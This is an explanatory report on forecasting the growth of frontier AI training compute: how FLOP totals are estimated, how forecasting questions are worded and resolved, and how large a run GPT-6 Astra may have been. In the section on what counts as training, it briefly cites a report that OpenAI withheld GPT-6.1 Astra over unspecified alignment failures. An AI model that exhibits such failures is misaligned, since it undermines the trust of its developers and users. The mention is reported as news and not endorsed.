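# Forecasting the growth of frontier AI training compute and the disclosure of large training runs

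## What training compute is and why people forecast it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer uses to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest models now take between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the main public database of these totals. Forecasting training compute means judging whether the largest training runs will grow by a given multiple before a given date, and whether anyone outside the company will find out. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether there will be a model trained with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. According to a press estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used slightly less than that.

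### What happens in a training run

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. The Italian weekly Internazionale compares them to knobs. The knobs start at random values, so at first the model can only guess. The training software gives the model part of a sentence, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software turns the knobs slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of words. Adjusting one knob once takes a few additions and multiplications, so the total amount of computation depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data. No single computer could handle this much work, so developers split the data into blocks and use tens of thousands of chips in parallel. A training run is this whole process for one model.

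Learning from a large amount of text in this way is called pre-training. It is the first stage of training and has traditionally been much larger than the second. The second stage, post-training, shapes the model for use, for instance by making it better at programming and mathematics. It now consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. Training compute includes both stages.

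The split between pre-training and post-training used to matter little, because most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then, around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. The numbers are rough, but they help explain why GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

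A saving of that kind runs out as post-training grows. Tripling post-training compute adds about 2 per cent to a run's total when it makes up a hundredth of that total, but doubles the total when it makes up half. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, and the estimate for Astra, if roughly right, supports this. A harder problem, raised in the same article, is how to define the total when developers use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the larger one.

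Training compute also leaves out the work that comes before the final run, such as trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. This work costs far more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, using estimates for OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. Their share of the computation was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

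A company's compute budget and its largest training run can move in opposite directions, which complicates forecasting. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5, released in 2025, had a smaller training run.

### Totals, speeds and capacity

A floating-point number is a decimal stored as a sign, a string of digits, and an exponent that locates the decimal point. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Many writers use "FLOPS" for operations per second, so this report uses FLOP for the number of operations and FLOP/s for the number per second.

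Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts the speed of the H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, at up to 67 trillion operations a second (FLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on the less precise 16-bit numbers that suffice for AI. The 16-bit figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which is of practically no use in training. Without it, the speed falls by about half, to roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 would take about five hours to train GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, and some 670 years to train GPT-4, from 2023. Real runs would take longer because chips achieve only part of their rated speed, a share that engineers call utilisation.

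The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run, minus the computation lost while chips wait. Training GPT-4 took OpenAI 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips of an older type, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

The capacity of a data centre is also a speed, though people often quote it as if it were the size of a model. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's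 *Trends in AI*. At full rated speed, such a site would perform 10^27 FLOP in roughly eight days. No known training run has clearly passed that total, which suggests that developers use much of their computing power for experiments and for serving customers. Capacity limits the size of a training run, but it is little help in predicting how close to that limit developers will go.

Compute figures also depend on the counting rules. As Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, Epoch AI adds up pre-training and fine-tuning, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, and gives an operation on 8-bit numbers the same weight as one on 16-bit numbers. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a developer who switches to the lower precision can record up to twice the FLOP on the same chips in the same number of days.

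### Powers of ten and the record runs

Numbers this large are easiest to handle as powers of ten. 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Suppose training compute starts at 10^24 FLOP and grows fivefold every year. It reaches 5 × 10^24 after one year, 2.5 × 10^25 after two, and 1.25 × 10^26 after three. The yearly increases get larger, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the points lie on a straight line that rises 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI reports this rate for frontier language models since 2020 and also expresses it as a doubling every 5.2 months.

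On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP is about 3.2 × 10^26, not 5.5 × 10^26. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is one doubling short of 10^27, or five months of growth at the trend rate.

The table lists runs that held the record, or probably held it, when the developer released the model.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
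| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimate, Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | just under 10^27 | Outside estimate in the press, Internazionale |

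The list omits two other systems between GPT-3 and GPT-4 that Epoch AI counts as record-breaking, Megatron-Turing NLG and Google's PaLM. It also omits Grok 3, which xAI released between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4.

The last row has the weakest support. Internazionale says its figures are estimates because the big companies give no details of how they train their systems. OpenAI has disclosed only hardware details about Astra's training. Its president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors on which AI models run), in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in late September 2026, after Astra's release, but this is weak evidence that Astra's run was smaller. The summary was probably out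 of date, because it gave the largest data centre less than half the capacity shown in Epoch AI's November figures.

Epoch AI labels the records in its database "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 30). Even if Astra's figure were rated "confident", the true total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this evidence whether the run passed 10^27. Estimates for older models also differ. For GPT-2, from 2019, Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Construction Physics gives 2.3 × 10^21.

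### Why people forecast it

People forecast training compute mainly because of its link to AI capabilities. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models' performance over roughly a decade to increases in scale, and calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Internazionale gives a small example in which several early GPT models continued the words "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 produced a senseless telephone dialogue. GPT-2 wrote a fluent biography full of errors, including that Einstein was born in Berlin. GPT-3.5, with some 500 times the compute of GPT-2, was mostly right. One prompt is weak evidence, but the trend agrees with what researchers have found over the past ten years.

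The link between compute and capability is much looser for individual models. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The very largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Astra leads Epoch AI's index of general capability with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it trails Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Compute forecasts are therefore more useful for predicting where the field will be in three years than for judging which of two current models is stronger.

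Large training runs are also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates $500 million to $1 billion for Astra by multiplying 100,000 chips by 90 to 120 days and by $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is correct, but the article gives no source for the length of the run.

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and that the computing performance a dollar of AI chips buys rises 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Most of that growth comes from higher spending and a smaller part from better chips, so a forecast that the trend will continue also assumes that spending will keep rising.

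People also forecast training compute to plan the electricity supply. Leading AI supercomputers contained more than 100,000 chips by early 2025 and consumed as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year, and that researchers expect it to be comparable by 2030 to what New York consumes today. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so anyone planning the power supply for training runs in 2028 has to guess their size now.

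Governments also have a reason to forecast training compute, since some regulatory frameworks use a fixed amount of it, such as 10^23 FLOP, to decide which models count as large. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute grows tenfold every 17 months, so a threshold that only one developer can reach today may cover most of the industry within a few years.

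## Writing a question that can be settled

Regulators who set a compute threshold and forecasters who predict when a developer will cross it both need someone to decide whether a given training run counts, usually without seeing the developer's records. Forecasting platforms call this decision resolution, and they write the rules for it before anyone makes a forecast. Public figures for training compute are so rough that two reasonable sets of rules can lead to opposite outcomes for the same model.

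### A fixed number or a multiple of the record

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as 10^27 FLOP. It stays the same while the question is open, and it can match a legal threshold. However, it gets easier to reach as the record rises. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question in September 2025, Grok 4 held the record, and reaching 10^27 meant doubling it. By 22 October 2026, the largest entry in Epoch AI's database was GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, so reaching 10^27 required an increase of only 6 per cent. Forecasts made in 2025 and late 2026 are therefore about very different amounts of growth, even though the question's wording is identical.

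Setting a question's threshold as a multiple of an earlier model's compute shows how much compute has grown. The forecasting site Metaculus used GPT-4 as the baseline for *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, a group of questions about when the public will be able to download models trained with far more compute. But nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which has a 90 per cent interval of a factor of about 30 either way. Ten times GPT-4's compute could therefore be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

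Even with better estimates, a multiple combines the error in the baseline with the error in the new model. If both estimates are "confident" and their errors are independent, the factor of 3 for each becomes a factor of about 4.7 for the ratio. Some of the error cancels when one analyst uses the same method for both runs, so 4.7 is probably too high. A simple remedy is to choose the multiple first and then state the threshold as a fixed number, such as "10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 on the opening day". The threshold then does not change if Epoch AI later revises the Grok 4 estimate.

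### The window

The RAND question covers about 20 months, which is long enough for the underlying trend to show and for one developer's delay to matter less. But the source of the figures could change its methods or shut down in that time. A three-month window largely avoids that risk, but it mostly tests whether forecasters can guess release dates.

A question also needs a second date, by which someone must settle it. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release, so a model released on 30 May may have no entry when the window closes on 31 May. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market called *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* One of its options was a public model of 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025. In March 2026 bettors still put this at 28 per cent, although the outcome was already fixed, so their doubt could only be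 about what had happened or how the market's creator would rule.

### Trained, published or disclosed

Training is the event that matters to anyone worried about what a model might do inside its developer's own systems, but outsiders can rarely observe it. *AI #188*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures. A question about training would have to cover a model like that, and whoever settled it would have to find out the size of a model that customers never used.

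Publication is easier to observe, but using it leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. Publication also needs a definition, because OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, and another developer might announce a model in May and release it in July. The 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* accepts the date of "publication, announcement, or release". It uses the 15th if only the month is known, and 1 July if only the year is known. A model that came out in January 2027 but that Epoch AI could date only to the year would be dated 1 July and miss a May 2027 deadline. This is unlikely to happen to a famous model but could happen to an obscure one from a developer that publishes little.

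Disclosure is the easiest event to check. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is whether Epoch AI will estimate that a training run has used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and anyone can look that up. But forecasters then have to predict how secretive developers will be as well as how large their runs will get. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that someone will train a large enough model in time, a 90 per cent chance that the developer will then release it before the deadline, and a 70 per cent chance that a public estimate will then put it over the threshold. Multiplying the three gives 57 per cent. (The chance of a "yes" is slightly higher, because an estimate can also put a smaller model over the threshold by mistake.) Anyone who read that 57 per cent as a forecast of computing power would badly underestimate the growth she expects.

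### Whose number counts

Developers know how much compute a training run used but seldom publish the figure. OpenAI called Astra's run its largest ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but the hardware details it gave omit the run's length and utilisation. Meta's account of its newest model, Muse Wonder, is even less precise. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026) reports that Meta trained the model on a cluster in Ohio that now holds hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but that number is only an upper limit on how many the run could have used.

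Outside estimates are easier to find, but they disagree. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a 2026 model at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and identifies it as "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model older than Astra, or possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If any published estimate counted, this guess would already have settled a 10^27 question as "yes". Naming one estimator in the question prevents that. Epoch AI is the natural choice because it publishes its methods and covers thousands of models.

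The rules also have to cover cases where no one publishes a figure. Defaulting to "no" is simple, but it treats a secret run as if it had never happened. Annulling the question is fairer to forecasters but leaves nothing to learn from. A third option is to let a panel decide. *Long list of AI questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a "resolution council" in many of its questions, meaning a group willing to work out the answer. A council can settle almost any question, but forecasters then have to predict how its members will judge it.

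### How the RAND question works

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened on 17 September 2025. Forecasters give one probability for US developers and another for everyone else, and the two need not sum to 100 per cent because both events can happen. The title refers to training a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, but the rules require the model's publication date in Epoch AI's database to be no later than 31 May 2027. A model that finishes training in April 2027 and comes out in June therefore does not count.

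A developer's direct statement about training compute takes precedence over any outside estimate. Without one, RAND's administrators use Epoch AI's figure regardless of its confidence label, so a "speculative" estimate of 10^27 counts as much as a "confident" one. A stricter rule could exclude the models that matter most, since developers of the largest ones often keep the details secret. If Epoch AI stops providing estimates, the administrators will consult experts and other research organisations.

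When a developer releases a model without disclosing its training compute, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the model qualifies, they resolve the question as of the model's publication date and do not score later forecasts, so that people can't collect easy points while the estimate is pending. RAND will also void the question if it emerges that a model published before the opening day had already used 10^27 FLOP. This is a real possibility because Grok 4's estimate was only a factor of two below that threshold. If xAI announced that the model had used 10^27 FLOP, RAND would have to void the question even if larger models had come out since.

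The rules have gaps:

- The experts come in only if Epoch AI stops providing estimates. If it keeps going but never sizes one particular model, the administrators could wait indefinitely.
- RAND tells readers to find American models by filtering for records whose country "is exactly" the United States, and foreign ones by filtering for records that do not include it. Taken literally, a model credited to both an American and a British organisation passes neither filter.
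- RAND points readers to the "Training compute" column, but the field list that DataHub gives for Epoch AI's data has a separate column for post-training compute. Epoch AI's documentation also assigns fine-tuning a column of its own, although Our World in Data describes the total as including it. Now that reinforcement learning can take a large share of a run, the choice of column could decide the outcome.

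### A model just under the line

Astra is about as hard a case as these rules could face. Its estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is below the 10^27 threshold, so the rules give a "no", but the shortfall is tiny compared with the uncertainty. When Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware, it usually has to assume a utilisation, and large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent. Raising that assumption from 30 to 32 per cent would turn an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 into slightly more than 10^27. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above the threshold is about 46 per cent for a "confident" estimate and nearly 49 per cent for a "speculative" one.

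That "no" is provisional, because OpenAI could publish a higher figure or Epoch AI could revise its own. In either case, RAND would resolve the US half as of 3 September 2026, Astra's release date, and leave every later forecast unscored. A forecast made in December 2026 will therefore be scored only if Astra stays below the line, so the best answer is the probability that some other model will cross it, assuming that Astra did not.

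The other model could be built on Astra. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pre-trained base model in the total for a model built on it, so OpenAI would need only another 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's training run, to bring a successor to 10^27. Whether that extra training counted would depend on which column Epoch AI recorded it in. The rules also have no procedure for the opposite case, in which RAND resolves the question as "yes" on an outside estimate and the developer later publishes a lower figure.

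Based on the October figures, the question is still open in December 2026, with about six months to run. On 17 December 2025, almost nine months before Astra, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd consensus of 81 per cent for a US developer and 55 per cent for a non-US one, up two points and one point respectively in ten days. The US figure should probably be higher now, since the record is so close to the threshold and PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. Neither fact is much evidence about developers outside the United States.

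### The annulled Metaculus question

An earlier question failed because only the US government could settle it. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) opened on 15 February 2024, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. Relying on the government was sensible at the time, because an executive order required developers to report runs above that size, so officials would see figures that the public would not. The 31 forecasters put the probability at 90 per cent.

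Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025. Its outcome entry gives no reason, but the cause was probably the revocation of the executive order, because Metaculus resolved *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) as "yes" on those grounds the same day. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP. The forecasters had probably been right about the technology, with ten months to spare, but they got no credit because the question had been annulled.

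Forecasters were aware of the political risk, and on the second question they gave an 89 per cent chance that the order would be revoked or materially amended before November 2028. But a forecaster who expected an annulment in that case had no reason to lower the 90 per cent forecast, because annulled questions do not affect scores. The RAND question is less likely to be annulled, since its administrators can turn to experts if Epoch AI stops publishing.

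### A better question

Much of the trouble with Astra comes from drawing a sharp line through a very uncertain estimate. Asking for the number itself avoids this. An estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 and one of 10.1 × 10^26 then give nearly the same result, and readers can still work out the probability of passing 10^27, or twice Astra's compute, from the range that forecasters give. Counting only models released after the question opens removes the need for a clause about older ones. Relying on Epoch AI alone loses little, because it enters the developer's own figure when there is one. Secrecy gets a separate question. For a question opening on 1 January 2027, the wording could be:

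> What is the largest training compute, in FLOP, that Epoch AI's database will show on 1 September 2027 for a model first available to customers between 1 January and 31 May 2027? The figure includes post-training and the training of any earlier model the developer built on. Models without a figure do not count. If the database has closed, or no eligible model has a figure, three experts named on the day the question opens will choose a figure from public evidence by 1 December 2027. The companion question is whether, on 1 September 2027, the database will show a training compute figure for the model that then leads Epoch AI's capability index.

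## Estimating how much compute a training run used

A forecasting question that uses Epoch AI's database usually depends on an estimate of training compute. Unless the developer has published its own total, Epoch AI's analysts calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, work out how much computation the developer's chips could have done, or infer the total from the model's test scores. The method depends on what the developer has revealed, and the error can range from a few per cent to a factor of 30.

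### Counting the operations

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. To predict each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. D includes repetitions, so text used three times counts three times.

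The formula is a shortcut that can overestimate the compute used to train a small model. Epoch AI went through the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, layer by layer and arrived at 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 36 per cent too high. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers, which the computer reads without multiplying anything. Without those parameters, the formula's estimate is within 5 per cent of the layer-by-layer count. Such tables make up a much smaller share of the parameters in today's models, so this error mostly disappears.

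The estimate 6 × N × D also leaves out some compute that grows with the length of the text. Transformers compare each token with the others in the same passage, and the compute this takes depends on the length of the passage as well as the number of parameters. The omission hardly matters for the 2017 model, which worked on sentences of about 20 tokens, but it can make the estimate noticeably too low for a model that trains on whole books or long programming sessions.

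The most common serious error in applying the formula is using the wrong N. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. N should count only the parameters that each token passes through, called the active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters out of a trillion, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Using the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high. Developers often advertise the total parameter count, so an analyst working from a press release can easily make this mistake.

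Counting operations is the best method when a developer properly reports both the parameter count and the amount of training data, and Epoch AI prefers it for that reason. Few of the leading developers report both. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP, but it could estimate the compute of only seven from parameters and data. None of the seven came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best known is Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

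### Counting chips and days

For most secretive developers, it is easier to find out about the chips than the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips used, each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, the utilisation (the fraction of that peak achieved), and the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. OpenAI did not give the number format or the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 per cent utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

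Utilisation is therefore a persistent weakness of the method. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and other chips, and outsiders can't see for how long. Within the usual range of 30 to 50 per cent, an assumption of 39 per cent is wrong by a factor of at most about 1.3. But that range is based on few observations. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation estimates for just 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend.

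GPT-4 allows a rough check. According to the leaked account described earlier, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. At full speed, those A100s would have done 6.5 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 30 per cent. That rate is plausible for a run in 2022, but it doesn't confirm the leak.

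A chip's rated speed depends on numerical precision, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Developers have steadily moved to lower-precision formats, and according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, this switch made training about eight times more power-efficient over ten years. An analyst therefore needs to know the format to choose the right rating. Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100. They did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic, and these missing details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

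Numerical precision affects estimates based on chip count and training time, but not those based on parameters and tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations in any number format, though chips finish sooner with shorter numbers. An analyst who works from chips and days and mistakes an 8-bit run for a 16-bit one will therefore underestimate its compute by a factor of two.

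Sometimes the only public information about a training run is its cost. An analyst can divide that cost by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then estimate compute as before. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large from its reported training cost and a cloud company's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic that suggested a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. From these it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10^25, close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

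### Working backwards from test scores

If neither the model's size nor its training hardware is known, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Its analysts collect scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) for models whose training compute they know. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. They then read off the compute that would normally produce each of the new model's scores and use the median as their estimate.

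Epoch AI tested the procedure on models whose training compute it knew, hiding those figures and estimating them from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90 per cent of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5. Among Chinese models, the procedure estimated 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen-2, against a true value of 3.0 × 10^24, and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-v2, against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24.

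An average error of 2.2 is low given how little information the method uses, but the test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because the hidden models resembled the ones Epoch AI used to fit the curves. Developers get better results from the same compute every year, so the method will overestimate the compute used to train newer models. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and recorded only that the model's training compute had probably passed 10^25 FLOP.

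The method can also produce estimates that are too low. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, seven times as much. Yet its comment on Claude Opus 4 groups the two as "next-generation" models of similar scale, which is inconsistent with those figures. The hardware available to OpenAI by then makes the lower figure the more doubtful one.

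Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, and Epoch AI does not apply the method to them. They score better partly because they use more computation on each question after training has ended, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would overestimate their training compute. Almost every leading model is now a reasoning model, so test scores have become nearly useless for estimating the training compute of the models that matter most to a forecast.

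### Sizing GPT-6 Astra

Two of the methods cannot be used for Astra. OpenAI has not published its parameter count or number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot count the operations. Test scores would not help even if Astra were an ordinary model, because it is at the ceiling of several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The curve relating scores to compute is S-shaped and flat at the top, so a model with ten times the compute would get the same scores.

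The main text of OpenAI's launch post has no chip count, run length or compute total, but two executives have commented on the chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of more than 100,000 GPUs, as described earlier. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote of "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer was wrong to read this as a count of server racks, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and the total would exceed seven million GPUs. Huang didn't specify which version of the Grace Blackwell chip OpenAI used, but the GB200 is a reasonable guess.

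If each GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros, then 100,000 of them have a theoretical peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they deliver 10^20 FLOP/s. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A run of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's reported figure, would take about 109 days.

This fits You's estimate, given to Transformer before Astra existed, that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. His reference point was the H100, and 100,000 GB200s at the assumed speed are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

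The length of the run is the weakest input. Infobae puts it at 90 to 120 days without naming a source. The range may be only a customary guess, since it is close to the 90 to 100 days in the GPT-4 leak. The run may have been longer. On 12 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference that the company's site in Abilene, Texas, was training what he hoped would be the world's best model. The web page *GPT 6*, which quotes him, takes this to be GPT-6. If so, training was under way 175 days before Astra's release on 3 September. Testing and preparation for launch took up part of that time, but training could easily have lasted five months.

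The table shows the total for 100,000 chips and 16-bit numbers.

| Length of run | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| 120 days | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^27 | 1.30 × 10^27 |
| 150 days | 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.30 × 10^27 | 1.62 × 10^27 |

For a training time within Infobae's range of 90 to 120 days, Astra could have used anywhere from 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, the chips would be up to twice as fast, and the top of that range could rise to as much as 2.6 × 10^27. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some steps need the longer format and faster chips sit idle more of the time. The total could also be higher because the chip count is given only as "more than 100,000". With 107,000 chips instead of 100,000, an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 would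 rise to slightly more than 10^27.

Other factors would lower the estimate. Brockman's number may be the most chips that OpenAI had working at once, with fewer at the start. Machines also break down in clusters of this size, and days lost to repairs add to the length of the run but not to its FLOP. Altogether, a fair range for Astra is about 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Its logarithmic midpoint is 1.1 × 10^27, so the hardware evidence alone gives no reason to think that Astra fell short of 10^27.

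The published figures do put it just short of 10^27, but they are probably a single estimate rather than two independent ones. Info Data traces the October press figure of almost 10^27 to a visualisation that Aatish Bhatia made for the New York Times from Epoch AI's estimates. Heffernan's figure of 9.4 × 10^26 also comes from Epoch AI's database. In all likelihood, Bhatia rounded the number that Heffernan quoted.

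### Grok 4 and the problem of reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the highest for any model before Astra. Epoch AI probably based it on the same kinds of evidence it used for Grok 2 and Grok 3: training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. xAI has talked about its chips more freely than its rivals have, which helps explain why Epoch AI rated its Grok 3 estimate "high-precision" but gave many of its estimates for OpenAI's models a lower rating. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

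Grok 4's total of 5 × 10^26 is only 4 × 10^25 above the 4.6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gave for Grok 3 in mid-2025. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3 and all of the earlier model's compute carried over, the new training made up only 8 per cent of the total. If xAI had instead used as much compute for new reinforcement learning as for everything before it, the total would have been about 9 × 10^26, close to Astra's. Alternatively, xAI may have started from a smaller base model and used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Grok 4's total is therefore compatible with very different runs, and outsiders know least about the reinforcement learning.

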